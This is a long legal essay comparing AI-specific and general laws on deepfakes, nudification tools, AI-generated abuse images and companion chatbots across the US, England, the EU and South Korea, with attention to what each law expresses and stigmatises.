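In the United States, passing a specific law to send a message may give a court a reason to strike it down. The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges are most suspicious of content-based restrictions, which are laws that restrict speech because of its topic or the opinion it expresses. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticise the mayor is content-based, but a ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night is not, because it applies whatever people are saying.

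A content-based restriction on speech usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning an aim of the highest importance, and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Fraud, defamation, threats and obscenity have little or no protection, so the First Amendment does not prevent the government from prosecuting someone who clones a voice to steal money.

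Legislators who restrict protected speech must therefore explain what their specific law achieves that existing law cannot. Supporters of the expressive case would answer that a specific law condemns the wrong by name. St. Paul, Minnesota, made much the same argument to the Supreme Court in 1992, and the Court treated it as a reason to rule against the city.

### The burning cross

In 1990 several teenagers allegedly burned a cross in the yard of a black family in St. Paul. The city charged one of them, known in court papers as R.A.V., under an ordinance against displaying symbols such as burning crosses and swastikas when the person knew, or should have known, that the symbol would arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court interpreted the ordinance to cover only "fighting words", insults likely to provoke immediate violence,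 which the First Amendment does not protect.

All nine justices sided with the teenager in R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul. Four thought the ordinance still covered too much protected speech. Antonin Scalia, writing for the other five, held that a government may not choose among fighting words according to the ideas they convey. Under the ordinance, he wrote, a protester could hold up a sign calling all anti-Catholic bigots misbegotten, but not one saying the same of all "papists".

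St. Paul argued that it needed a specific ban to show minority groups that the majority did not condone group hatred. Scalia replied that a majority must express its preferences in some way other than silencing speech for its content. He accepted that protecting these groups was a compelling interest, but said a ban on all fighting words would have protected them just as well. The narrower ordinance added only a display of the council's "special hostility" towards certain biases, which the First Amendment forbids. He also listed the general laws that prosecutors could have used, including those on threats and arson, which carried up to five years in prison, while the ordinance created only a misdemeanour.

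An arson conviction would have punished the teenager for damaging property, but it would not have recorded the racial terror. Scalia did not deny that a more accurate label might be better, but his ruling limits how a city may express one. The city can condemn racism in speeches, resolutions and school lessons, but it cannot punish only the insults whose ideas it hates most.

He did allow a government to single out part of an unprotected category of speech when its reason for doing so is the reason the whole category is unprotected. For example, Congress can specially punish threats against the president because the reasons for banning threats apply with particular force to him.

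### Heavier sentences for a biased motive

A year later, in Wisconsin v. Mitchell, the Court unanimously upheld a law that condemned racism in a different way, by allowing longer sentences for racially motivated crimes. Todd Mitchell, a young black man, had been discussing a film scene in which a white man beats a black boy. He then pointed out a white 14-year-old in the street, and his group beat the teenager so badly that he was in a coma for four days. The maximum sentence for the battery was two years, but the law raised it to seven because the jury found that Mitchell had chosen his victim by race. He received four years.

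Chief Justice William Rehnquist distinguished the case from St. Paul's, reasoning that the ordinance targeted expression, whereas Wisconsin was punishing a beating. Judges had long considered motive in sentencing. Wisconsin also had a reason beyond disliking racist ideas, because it believed that bias-motivated attacks cause distinct emotional harm, provoke retaliation and unsettle communities.

An aggravating factor may therefore survive where a specific speech offence would fail. A state could probably raise the maximum sentence for fraud when the criminal used a cloned voice, even if its legislators openly said they wanted to condemn the practice. Since 2000 the Supreme Court has required prosecutors to prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, almost any fact that raises a maximum sentence. This makes an American aggravating factor more like a separate offence than Italy's is.

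Legislators cannot attach an aggravating factor to speech that is lawful to begin with, and most political deepfakes are lawful. Attaching one to a speech crime would not always avoid the problem in R.A.V., where the Court struck down an ordinance even though it covered only fighting words, which are unprotected. A factor that increased the sentence for threats only when they mocked the governing party would have the same defect as that ordinance.

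Using AI is a method of making speech and does not convey any particular idea. A rule that applied equally to all AI-made speech might not be content-based, but it would cover film effects and satnav voices. If legislators limit the rule to fakes of candidates or to sexual fakes, they are choosing by content. Fair labelling also leads them to choose by content, because an accurate name for the wrong has to mention what the picture shows.

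### California's election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers' account of the case, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

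One of the laws, AB 2839, restricted election material that had been digitally made or altered so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. It covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, and anyone who received one could sue. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled the law unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025).

The judge readily found the law content-based, since it applied only to speech about elections. It also favoured one side of an argument, because it prohibited fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that flattered her, which could deceive voters just as much. Candidates could post fakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer, but other people could not.

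Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest. He noted that deepfakes had already deceived voters, citing robocalls in President Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The state lost because it had not shown that it needed this law. Mendez wrote that privacy, copyright and defamation claims "already provide recourse" to people whose reputations suffer from altered depictions. Fact-checking and counter-speech (answering a falsehood with more speech) were further alternatives. California's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract, but the judge preferred evidence that tools such as X's Community Notes already worked at scale.

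His point about defamation is the weakest part of the reasoning. A politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and the election will usually be over before the trial. Misled voters have no claim at all. These limits of defamation law would have been a serious reply to him if California had restricted only fakes made to deceive.

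But AB 2839 went much further, covering jokes unless they carried a disclaimer so large that it could fill the whole screen, which Mendez said "would kill the joke". The state's lawyer would not say whether the law applied to the Harris video, and Mendez held that the law's test of likely harm to a candidate's prospects was too vague. He barred California from enforcing the law against the people who had sued, though anyone else would surely cite his decision.

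The second law, AB 2655, failed for a different reason. It would have required large platforms to remove users' election deepfakes on request, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. In *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*, X's lawyers, Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026), rely on Section 230 and note that Mendez did not decide whether this law violates the First Amendment. Other parties do raise the First Amendment, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet, and it could decide the case without considering whether defamation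 law is enough.

Judges elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a federal judge rejected Hawaii's election deepfake law in January because the state had not shown that educating voters would work less well. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law. A challenge to Minnesota's law has made less progress, but for a procedural reason. According to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026), the 8th Circuit agreed that a state politician could sue but refused to block the law for now because she had waited 16 months to ask.

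### Images of children who do not exist

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors say he used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a child under 16. The government conceded that the images did not depict any actual child.

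Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. He relied on Stanley v. Georgia (1969), which held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene films at home. In 1990 the Supreme Court made an exception for sexual images of real children, because the state was protecting the victims and not trying to control the viewer's mind.

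The full opinion, reprinted in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), reviews the government's four arguments for extending that exception to imaginary children. The government argued that abusers might use the images to groom real children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that banning them might shrink the market for real abuse images, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, when it struck down an earlier ban, and Lee thought the government had added nothing to them. He expressed misgivings, but said that only the Supreme Court could reconsider its precedents.

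The statute covers drawings as well as generated images, so the ruling is not about singling out AI. It is relevant because the state could not rely on condemnation alone. American courts require some connection to harm before the state may punish someone for keeping pictures at home, however contemptible they are. An English court can convict someone for possessing the same realistic pictures without asking whether the child in them exists.

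The decision leaves much conduct open to prosecution. Anderegg still faces charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images, because the appeal did not cover those charges. Prosecutors can still charge people who possess images of real children. The 2002 ruling did not address the ban on "morphed" images, in which someone alters an innocent picture of a real child, because nobody had challenged it. The Court did remark that such images affect the interests of real children.

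In a separate opinion that one colleague joined, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. He mentioned research that found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. He suggested that if demand for generated images creates demand for real ones as training material, the reasoning that allowed the 1990 exception might apply again. The government had not made this argument, which is stronger than the ones it did make because it is based on harm that the generated images do to real children.

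### Are narrow laws better tailored?

Defenders of specific laws can argue that strict scrutiny favors such laws, because a general law broad enough to cover every harmful fake would restrict far more speech than a narrow one. The English communications offence used against Alex Woolf covers "grossly offensive" messages, and an American court would almost certainly strike down a ban on those. An offence limited to sharing realistic sexual images of a person without her consent would be much more likely to survive.

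American experience gives this reply some support. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and Congress responded with a narrower offence covering only people who tell such lies to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit. Mendez similarly suggested that California could have confined its law to false speech that actually causes voter interference or intimidation, or to demonstrably false statements about matters such as the time and place of voting. He also suggested that the state could have let only candidates who were harmed sue.

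R.A.V. appears to support the opposite view, since St. Paul lost partly because its ordinance was too selective. Justice Byron White objected that a city wanting to ban some fighting words now had to ban them all. The cases are easier to reconcile if one looks at how each law is narrowed. Legislators do well to narrow an offence by harm, consent or deception rather than by opinion or speaker.

Limiting a ban to one method of making speech helps only if the method is related to the harm. A state that banned AI-generated calls giving the wrong polling date, but allowed an impressionist to make the same calls, would have to explain the difference. It might point to AI's low cost and speed, but a ban covering both kinds of call would protect voters better and be easier to defend.

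The criminal provisions of the Take It Down Act are the obvious next test. James Strahler pleaded guilty under them, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they are constitutional. Congress drafted them with some care. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person depicted did not consent, that a reasonable person could not tell the image from a real one, that it does not depict a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Harris parody would fall outside these limits on several grounds.

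State supreme courts in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, with Vermont and Minnesota applying strict scrutiny. These courts relied heavily on privacy, however, and a defendant will argue, as SpaceXSI does in London, that a fake reveals nothing private. The government would do better to answer that a woman is entitled to refuse to appear in sexual images at all than that the offence prevents deception. A judge might ask why a label reading "fake" would not be enough to prevent deception, but a label does nothing to restore the woman's choice.

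## Tool offences, market bans and liability aimed at AI companies

The man in the invented case could make his picture in seconds because a company had built the app and put it where he would find it. Using AI did not change the wrong he did to his colleague. The company, however, never meets the women in the pictures and may help make thousands of such pictures a day, which no skilled forger ever did. The expressive argument may therefore work better for prohibitions aimed at suppliers than for those aimed at users.

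### The offence of supplying the app

Section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, inserted by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A supplier commits the offence if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think he was supplying the thing for that use, even if he says he sold a photo editor and his customers chose to use it that way.

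An app that advertises itself as a way to undress classmates would obviously qualify, but a general image generator with weak filters is a harder case. Baroness Levitt, the minister who introduced the section, told the House of Lords that it applies whether or not generating such images is the tool's primary purpose (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

A supplier has a defence if he can prove that he took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to make such images without the consent of the person shown. As Hanson and Levitt explained, the offence covers generators even if people use them to make consensual images. It therefore covers an app for couples who want pictures of each other, and the app's owner would need to show that he had seriously tried to check for consent.

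The maximum sentence is three years, which is longer than the maximum for customers who make or share the images. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is guilty too. This matters because a court can fine a company but can't imprison it.

General law could already reach some suppliers. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that someone will commit the crime and that the act will help. But the prosecutor must prove what the supplier believed. The maximum sentence is also the one for the crime he assisted, so a supplier who helped ten thousand customers make images might face at most six months. And he would be convicted only of helping with other people's wrongs, which is too mild a label for someone who built a business on them.

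The case for a separate label is therefore good, but section 66I may apply that label to too many people. Baroness Kidron complained in the same debate that the government's proposals put too much emphasis on intention. Levitt replied that the criminal law rarely punishes accidents, and Kidron answered that someone who accidentally poisons children's food does not "get a free pass". Section 66I is closer to Kidron's position than Levitt's reply suggests. It does not mention intention or knowledge, and like English food law it combines an objective test with a defence for people who took proper precautions. But judges sometimes read a requirement of knowledge into serious offences, and might do so here.

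If they don't, the same conviction will cover the owner of the classmates app and the founder of a general image tool who neglected his filters. Both will have committed a sexual offence, and either will have to register with the police as a sex offender if sentenced to 12 months or more. The careless founder could reasonably object that this label is too harsh.

Police will also influence what the label comes to mean. The offence came into force at the end of June, but the Home Office did not publish its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October.

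### Generators of child abuse images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates a more severe offence for tools that make sexual images of children. The offence covers making, supplying or possessing such a tool and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It has no reasonable-person test and no defence of having taken reasonable steps, but someone who possesses or supplies the tool can try to prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Ministers had not brought the offence into force by late August 2026.

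Levitt explained that the adult offence doesn't cover possession because many people use nudification tools through a website and never possess the software. A possession offence would apply to someone who downloaded the program but not to someone who used it online. The same is true of tools for making child abuse images, but possessing those is an offence, which suggests that Parliament was willing to accept this inconsistency for the more serious wrong.

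The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the child abuse offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence targets people who further train an ordinary model on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, sometimes to sell it. The images these models produce were already illegal, but the law did not cover the models themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

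If a model was trained on images of real abuse, the child in them can complain about the model itself, even before anyone has used it. Someone who kept the model could not be guilty of possessing pictures it had not yet made. Yet the tool offence would also cover a program trained on lawful pictures and then adapted to make cartoons of child abuse, so a conviction wouldn't show whether the offender had used images of a real child's abuse. Parliament could condemn that use specifically by making it an aggravated form of the offence.

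The factsheet gives a labelling argument for another of the Act's new offences, running or moderating websites for sharing abuse images. Prosecutors had mostly charged these people with offences concerning the images themselves, and ministers wanted charges "commensurate to the severity" of running the site. The argument doesn't depend on AI and would apply equally to someone who ran a postal exchange of photographs.

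### Does an EU fine censure?

The EU has banned similar tools by adding them to the prohibited practices in Article 5 of its AI Act. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company may not market an AI system whose intended purpose is to generate child abuse material, or realistic sexual images or recordings of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers a system not meant for this if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes and it lacks reasonable safeguards.

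The EU ban is clearer about general image tools than the English offence. The lack of safeguards is part of what the ban prohibits, whereas an English defendant has to prove that his safeguards were good enough. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that added the ban, lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A company that sells a tool for making intimate images needs a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

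The ban does not cover a man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of his colleague, because the AI Act does not apply to personal, non-professional use. It also would not cover a website whose staff made fake nudes by hand, since the website would not be supplying an AI system. That website could be committing a crime under section 66I, because "thing" includes a service. Limiting the ban to AI therefore leaves out a business that wrongs women in the same way, though few such businesses are likely to survive competition from software.

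The amount of a fine under this ban does not alone determine whether it is censure or only a price. Feinberg distinguished a fine for shoplifting from a parking ticket by the public blame it carries, and the signs of such blame here are mixed.

The preamble describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, and says an explicit prohibition is urgently needed. Breaches fall in the highest band of fines, with a limit more than twice that for failing to mark AI output as artificial, according to Jarovsky. The bands rank wrongs by seriousness, which American fraud law does not do. The preamble also says that penalties for breaking the ban may be "of a criminal nature" and that member states should not punish anyone twice for the same conduct. EU competition law, by contrast, states that its fines for cartels are not criminal.

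However, the ban is part of internal market law, in a regulation mainly meant to simplify compliance. When a regulator finds a breach, the finding will normally be that a company marketed a system without adequate safeguards, and it need not mention any woman shown in the system's images.

The size of the fine may also convey the wrong degree of blame. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, so a specialist nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000. A huge platform with poor filters could face billions. This makes sense as a way to deter companies without bankrupting small ones, but a company isn't normally less to blame because it is small, and the small firm in this example built its whole product for the prohibited purpose.

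A regulator can still censure a company by publishing a decision that explains what the company did and whom it harmed. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how regulators will write their decisions.

Some people doubted that the EU needed a new ban. A comment in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of national governments' responses to the draft, warned against duplicating EU laws that already regulated the subject. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm article, notes that the European Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland had each opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those from Grok, before the ban applied, so older law had some reach. But data protection and platform rules mostly concern how a company handles personal data or the risks on its service,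 while the ban condemns the earlier step of putting the tool on sale.

### When a wrong becomes a defect

People who sue AI companies also want courts to express something. The philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues that tort law, the part of civil law that covers injuries and other wrongs, has expressive aims. When a court holds someone liable, it declares that the defendant wronged the claimant and so defends the claimant's standing as someone whom others may not treat that way. In 2017 a Denver jury awarded the singer Taylor Swift the one dollar she had requested from a radio presenter who had groped her. She sought the verdict rather than compensation.

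The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky hold the related view that a tort is a wrong that one person does to another, and that the state gives the victim a way to hold the wrongdoer to account. They see damages as part of holding the wrongdoer to account, and not only as a way to move money to people who have had bad luck.

Product liability fits these accounts awkwardly because a claimant who proves a defect need not show that the company was at fault. Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill on liability for AI systems, a developer that had "exercised all possible care" would still be liable for harm from a dangerously defective system. A judge could therefore rule for the claimant because the company sold something unsafe, while also finding that nobody there was careless.

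Goldberg and Zipursky would reject the idea that such a claimant has won only money. They regard injuring someone by selling a defective product as a wrong in itself, even if the seller took great care. Someone who breaks a promise after trying hard to keep it has still let the other person down, and strict liability can work in a similar way. This argument is persuasive for an exploding bottle, because the company in effect promised that the bottle was safe to hold, and the customer who lost an eye can say that the company let her down.

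The argument for relying on product liability is less persuasive when the claimant's complaint is about how the company treated people. If the colleague in the invented case sued the app's maker for a defect, she would be arguing that the app was a poor example of its kind, although it worked as intended. Her objection is that the company chose to make money by letting strangers digitally undress her.

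General law also lets her sue for negligence, which requires fault, and American juries can add punitive damages when a company consciously disregards people's safety. In the 1970s a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank in its Pinto car. The trial judge cut the sum to $3.5 million, but the verdict still clearly condemned Ford's conduct.

### Laws that make software a product

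The EU considered two liability proposals and adopted the one that does not require a court to find fault, the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. The other, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have applied to claims based on fault. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

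The abandoned directive would have made it easier to prove fault against companies whose systems outsiders can't inspect, but it would not have created a new wrong. Claimants can still allege fault under national law, with less help in obtaining and using evidence. Many will presumably bring the easier claim instead, which leads to a finding about the product and not about the company's fault.

The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, applies specifically to AI but uses quite traditional categories of liability. It would let people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or a dangerous defect. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a press release from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin says "our message to AI companies" is to keep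 innovating but do it responsibly, a responsibility that product law has placed on makers of cars and ladders for decades.

The bill would still change the law, because software sold as a service has usually been less exposed to liability than physical products, according to McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*. The bill also defines harm to include emotional distress and injury to reputation, so a woman who was humiliated but not ill could claim under it, though not under the European directive.

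A claimant who alleges a defective design normally has to show that the company could reasonably have chosen a safer one. This is hard to show for a nudification app, because an app that refuses to nudify is just a photo editor. The bill waives the requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". American product law already recognises a similar exception, and a jury that applied it would come close to finding that the company should never have sold the app.

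The bill has made little progress. Two more senators became sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but the legislative tracker PolicySoup still showed it in committee in June (*S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*). That month, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only the Take It Down Act as enacted.

### One injury and three findings

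The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot ended without any finding. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, spent months talking to its chatbots and then killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She accepted that the app was a product where the claims concerned flaws in its design rather than the ideas or expression within it. In January 2026 Garcia and the company told the court they had agreed to settle.

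Conway's distinction kept Garcia from fully expressing her complaint. She objected largely to what the chatbot had said to her son, but product law let her challenge only how the company had built it. This approach has a constitutional advantage, because a law aimed at a chatbot's words invites a First Amendment challenge. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors evidently had this in mind, since the bill's findings describe it as regulating products "without implicating expressive speech".

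To see what a finding could establish, suppose a 15-year-old in California talks every night for four months to a companion chatbot that plays his girlfriend. He tells it that he is thinking of killing himself. The chatbot stays in character, replies that it would miss him and never mentions a helpline. He attempts suicide and survives, and his mother reads the messages at the hospital.

Her lawyers could use product liability, ordinary negligence or California's companion chatbot law, which the state wrote for cases like this. That law requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. Someone injured by a breach can sue.

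| Claim | What the lawyers must prove | What a win would establish | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability for a defect | The app was unsafe when the company supplied it, and this harmed the boy | The company supplied an unsafe product, perhaps despite taking care | No |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this harmed him | The company was careless about his safety | No |
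| Companion chatbot law | The company broke one of the law's duties, and this injured him | The company ran a companion chatbot without a safeguard the state requires | Yes |

The companion chatbot law would give the mother the most specific finding, that California had foreseen this danger and the company had ignored a precaution meant for people like her son. But a list of required precautions can leave out what went wrong. If the company had adopted and published a protocol, but the protocol failed to recognise the way the boy wrote, the company might have complied with the law, and the mother would learn that it had done its duty. A negligence claim could still succeed, because a jury could decide that a reasonable company would have tested the protocol on the way teenagers talk.

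Negligence also comes closest to treating the boy as someone the company had wronged. Its weakness is that it covers many failings, from a wet supermarket floor to a botched operation. If the company had designed the chatbot to make lonely children dependent on it because dependent users stay longer, that would be more than carelessness. It would be exploitation, and a legislature could reasonably create a duty that names it.

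The human-forger test also applies here. If the company had hired people to write the girlfriend's messages, as some adult chat services do, the mother would be at least as angry, and she could blame the particular person who read her son's message and went on flirting. With the chatbot there may have been no such person. Old categories that require somebody to have said something cruel or reckless don't fit, and the company's wrong was offering a child something that acted like a friend while nobody was watching.

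This is a better argument for an AI-specific duty than any that applies to users, because the complaint changes when a person replaces the machine. Even so, the law would not strictly have to mention AI. A duty on anyone who sells simulated relationships to children would cover both the chat service and the chatbot, and could require each to have a responsible adult see messages like the boy's. But most of the practical detail, such as testing what a model will say, would concern AI, so a legislature would gain less by leaving the term out than it does with sexual deepfakes.

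### General law against AI companies

The case for relying on general law against companies is stronger than product liability alone may suggest. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency was using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The practices of a chatbot company that endangered the boy could plausibly meet that definition, even if Congress never foresaw chatbots.

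The agency has also used the power to protect people who never bought anything. In 2018 it and the state of Nevada obtained a court order shutting down MyEx, a website that published intimate pictures without consent and charged people to remove them. The case did not require a statute about such websites, and the operators had to pay more than $2 million.

General law can also express something that an AI-specific rule can't, which is that a company must follow existing law even when its product is new. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, made this point in 2023 when she announced that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Each AI-specific duty could weaken that message somewhat, because companies can argue that whatever the new law prohibits must have been lawful before. Legislators can counter this argument by stating that older remedies still apply,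 as the EU did when it added its ban, but they have to remember to include that statement.

"Unfair" and "deceptive" are also words that ordinary people use for moral criticism, unlike "defective" or "purported intimate image generator". But the agency often settles its cases without the company admitting wrongdoing.

A lawsuit from November 2026 tests how far this approach can go. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They cite statements by the companies' leaders about the danger to humanity.

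The suit shows how adaptable general law is, since the plaintiffs did not need to wait for a legislature. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property through the practice, an odd requirement when the danger is to everyone. If they won, the judge would have found that the companies did business unfairly. People who think that building these models recklessly endangers human life would find that label far too weak, much as a harassment conviction is too weak for a sexual deepfake.

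People widely agree that making a sexual deepfake of a colleague is wrong and argue over what to call it, but there is no such agreement about training a more capable model. A legislature is better placed than a judge interpreting a statute about business practices to decide whether that should count as a wrong.

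## Stigma: what a specific offence adds

Defenders of new offences hope, among other things, that the offender will get the stigma he deserves, meaning he will lose standing with other people. No judge decides how much standing he loses. In the invented case, colleagues might stop having lunch with the man who made the picture, and his sister might stop leaving her children with him.

An act can carry a stigma before a court has convicted anyone of it. If everyone in an office thinks that making fake nudes of colleagues is contemptible, the stigma attaches to the act. It attaches to the person when people begin to treat him as a bad or dangerous person. *Examining Sex- and Sexuality-Based Bias in Punitive Attitudes Toward Offenders* (2024) measures stigma towards the person by asking how dangerous an offender seems and how much distance people would keep from him.

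Stigma on a person is deserved if it roughly matches what he did, and excessive if it goes much further or lasts much longer. Colleagues who avoid him for a year are responding to what he did, but employers who mistake him for a rapist 20 years later are not. A society can condemn an act strongly and still take back the people who have done it, as Britain mostly does with drink-driving.

### What a conviction carries with it

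More people learn the name of the offence than any other feature of a conviction, but other features matter too. One is whether the offence counts as sexual. England's creation offence does, unlike harassment. But the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* did not add it to the list of offences that require offenders to notify the police of their address and travel plans, so someone convicted only of making a deepfake does not go on what is known as the sex offenders register.

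A man who shares a deepfake for sexual gratification may have to register as a sex offender, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*. Someone who sends the same image purely to humiliate a colleague would not have to, although many people would think him worse. Registration exists to manage risk rather than measure blame, but neighbours who hear about it are unlikely to make that distinction.

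The length of a sentence affects how long the stigma lasts. In England, a conviction that led to a prison term of a year or less becomes "spent" 12 months after the term ends, and the offender then doesn't have to mention it when applying for most jobs. The rules are stricter for teaching and some other work. A low maximum sentence therefore limits how long most employers can hold the conviction against the offender.

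News coverage can outweigh all of this. In Australia, William Yeates avoided prison, and the judge found no malicious motive, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). But he was a law student, and anyone who searches for his name will now find the case. Mamamia reported that he told the court he lived in constant shame.

### The maximum sentence as a message

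Ministers first drafted the English creation offence with a fine as the only punishment. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records Baroness Owen, the Conservative peer who had campaigned for the offence, telling the House of Lords that two survivors had independently called the proposal insulting. She could not understand a legal system that punished fly-tipping, the illegal dumping of rubbish, more heavily than the violation of her consent. The minister, Lord Ponsonby, replied that prosecutors would probably charge the offence together with others that carried prison sentences, such as threatening to share the image.

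His reply addressed the total punishment an offender might receive, but the survivors were objecting to how the state had ranked the seriousness of the offence. The Northern Times reported that peers voted by 302 to 132 to allow imprisonment. The maximum is now six months, while fly-tipping still carries up to five years.

A specific offence can signal that a wrong is minor. Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crime, can try the creation offence, and its maximum penalty is the same as for common assault. Before February 2026 a victim could believe that Parliament had not yet considered the problem, but she now knows that it did and chose that maximum.

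That may be the right ranking for a picture nobody else sees, but the offence has no more serious version for someone who makes hundreds of them. Parliament has been stricter about real pictures. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, secretly taking an intimate photograph to humiliate someone or for sexual gratification will carry up to two years in prison, though ministers had not yet brought the offence into force in July 2026. An offender who acted for gratification may also have to register as a sex offender.

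The general offences can also be compared with the specific ones by maximum sentence. CPS guidance on social media gives a maximum of two years for sending a malicious communication, an offence that covers indecent and grossly offensive messages. Bailie gives the Australian and South Korean maximums for the specific offences.

| Conduct | Maximum for the specific offence | Maximum for a general offence |
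|---|---|---|
| England: making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it | 6 months | Usually no offence applies |
| England: sharing one to cause distress | 2 years | 2 years for a malicious communication |
| Australia (federal law): sharing one online | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered it | 5 years for harassing or offensive use of the internet |
| South Korea: making or distributing one | 7 years | 1 year for distributing obscene material online |

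England's sharing offence does not raise the maximum sentence, so any extra stigma has to come from its name and its classification as sexual. South Korea's offence raises the maximum by six years. Until 2024, it punished makers only if they intended to distribute the images, with a maximum of five years. CBS News reported that the 2024 amendment raised this maximum to seven years and applied it whatever the maker intended. Judges there can still impose a fine instead.

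A high maximum sentence also conveys less if legislators use it for everything. Jung (2026) reports on a South Korean bill that would criminalise sexual images of people who do not exist, after a court in Goyang acquitted a man over AI-generated nudes. The maximums would again be seven years for making or distributing the images and three for possessing or watching them. A man who made sexual images of an invented woman would face the same maximum as one who used his colleague's face, so the maximum would no longer show that the second man had wronged a real person.

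### How much the public condemns the act

Americans already strongly condemned sexual deepfakes before most of these laws existed. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of US adults, who considered such videos extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted their makers punished as criminals. Labelling a sexual deepfake as fictional did not make it seem less wrong, although the same label made non-sexual deepfakes seem substantially less wrong. People evidently object to the sexual use of someone more than to the deception. In a follow-up study, participants judged making and spreading a sexual deepfake to be as harmful as spreading a real intimate image, and slightly more blameworthy.

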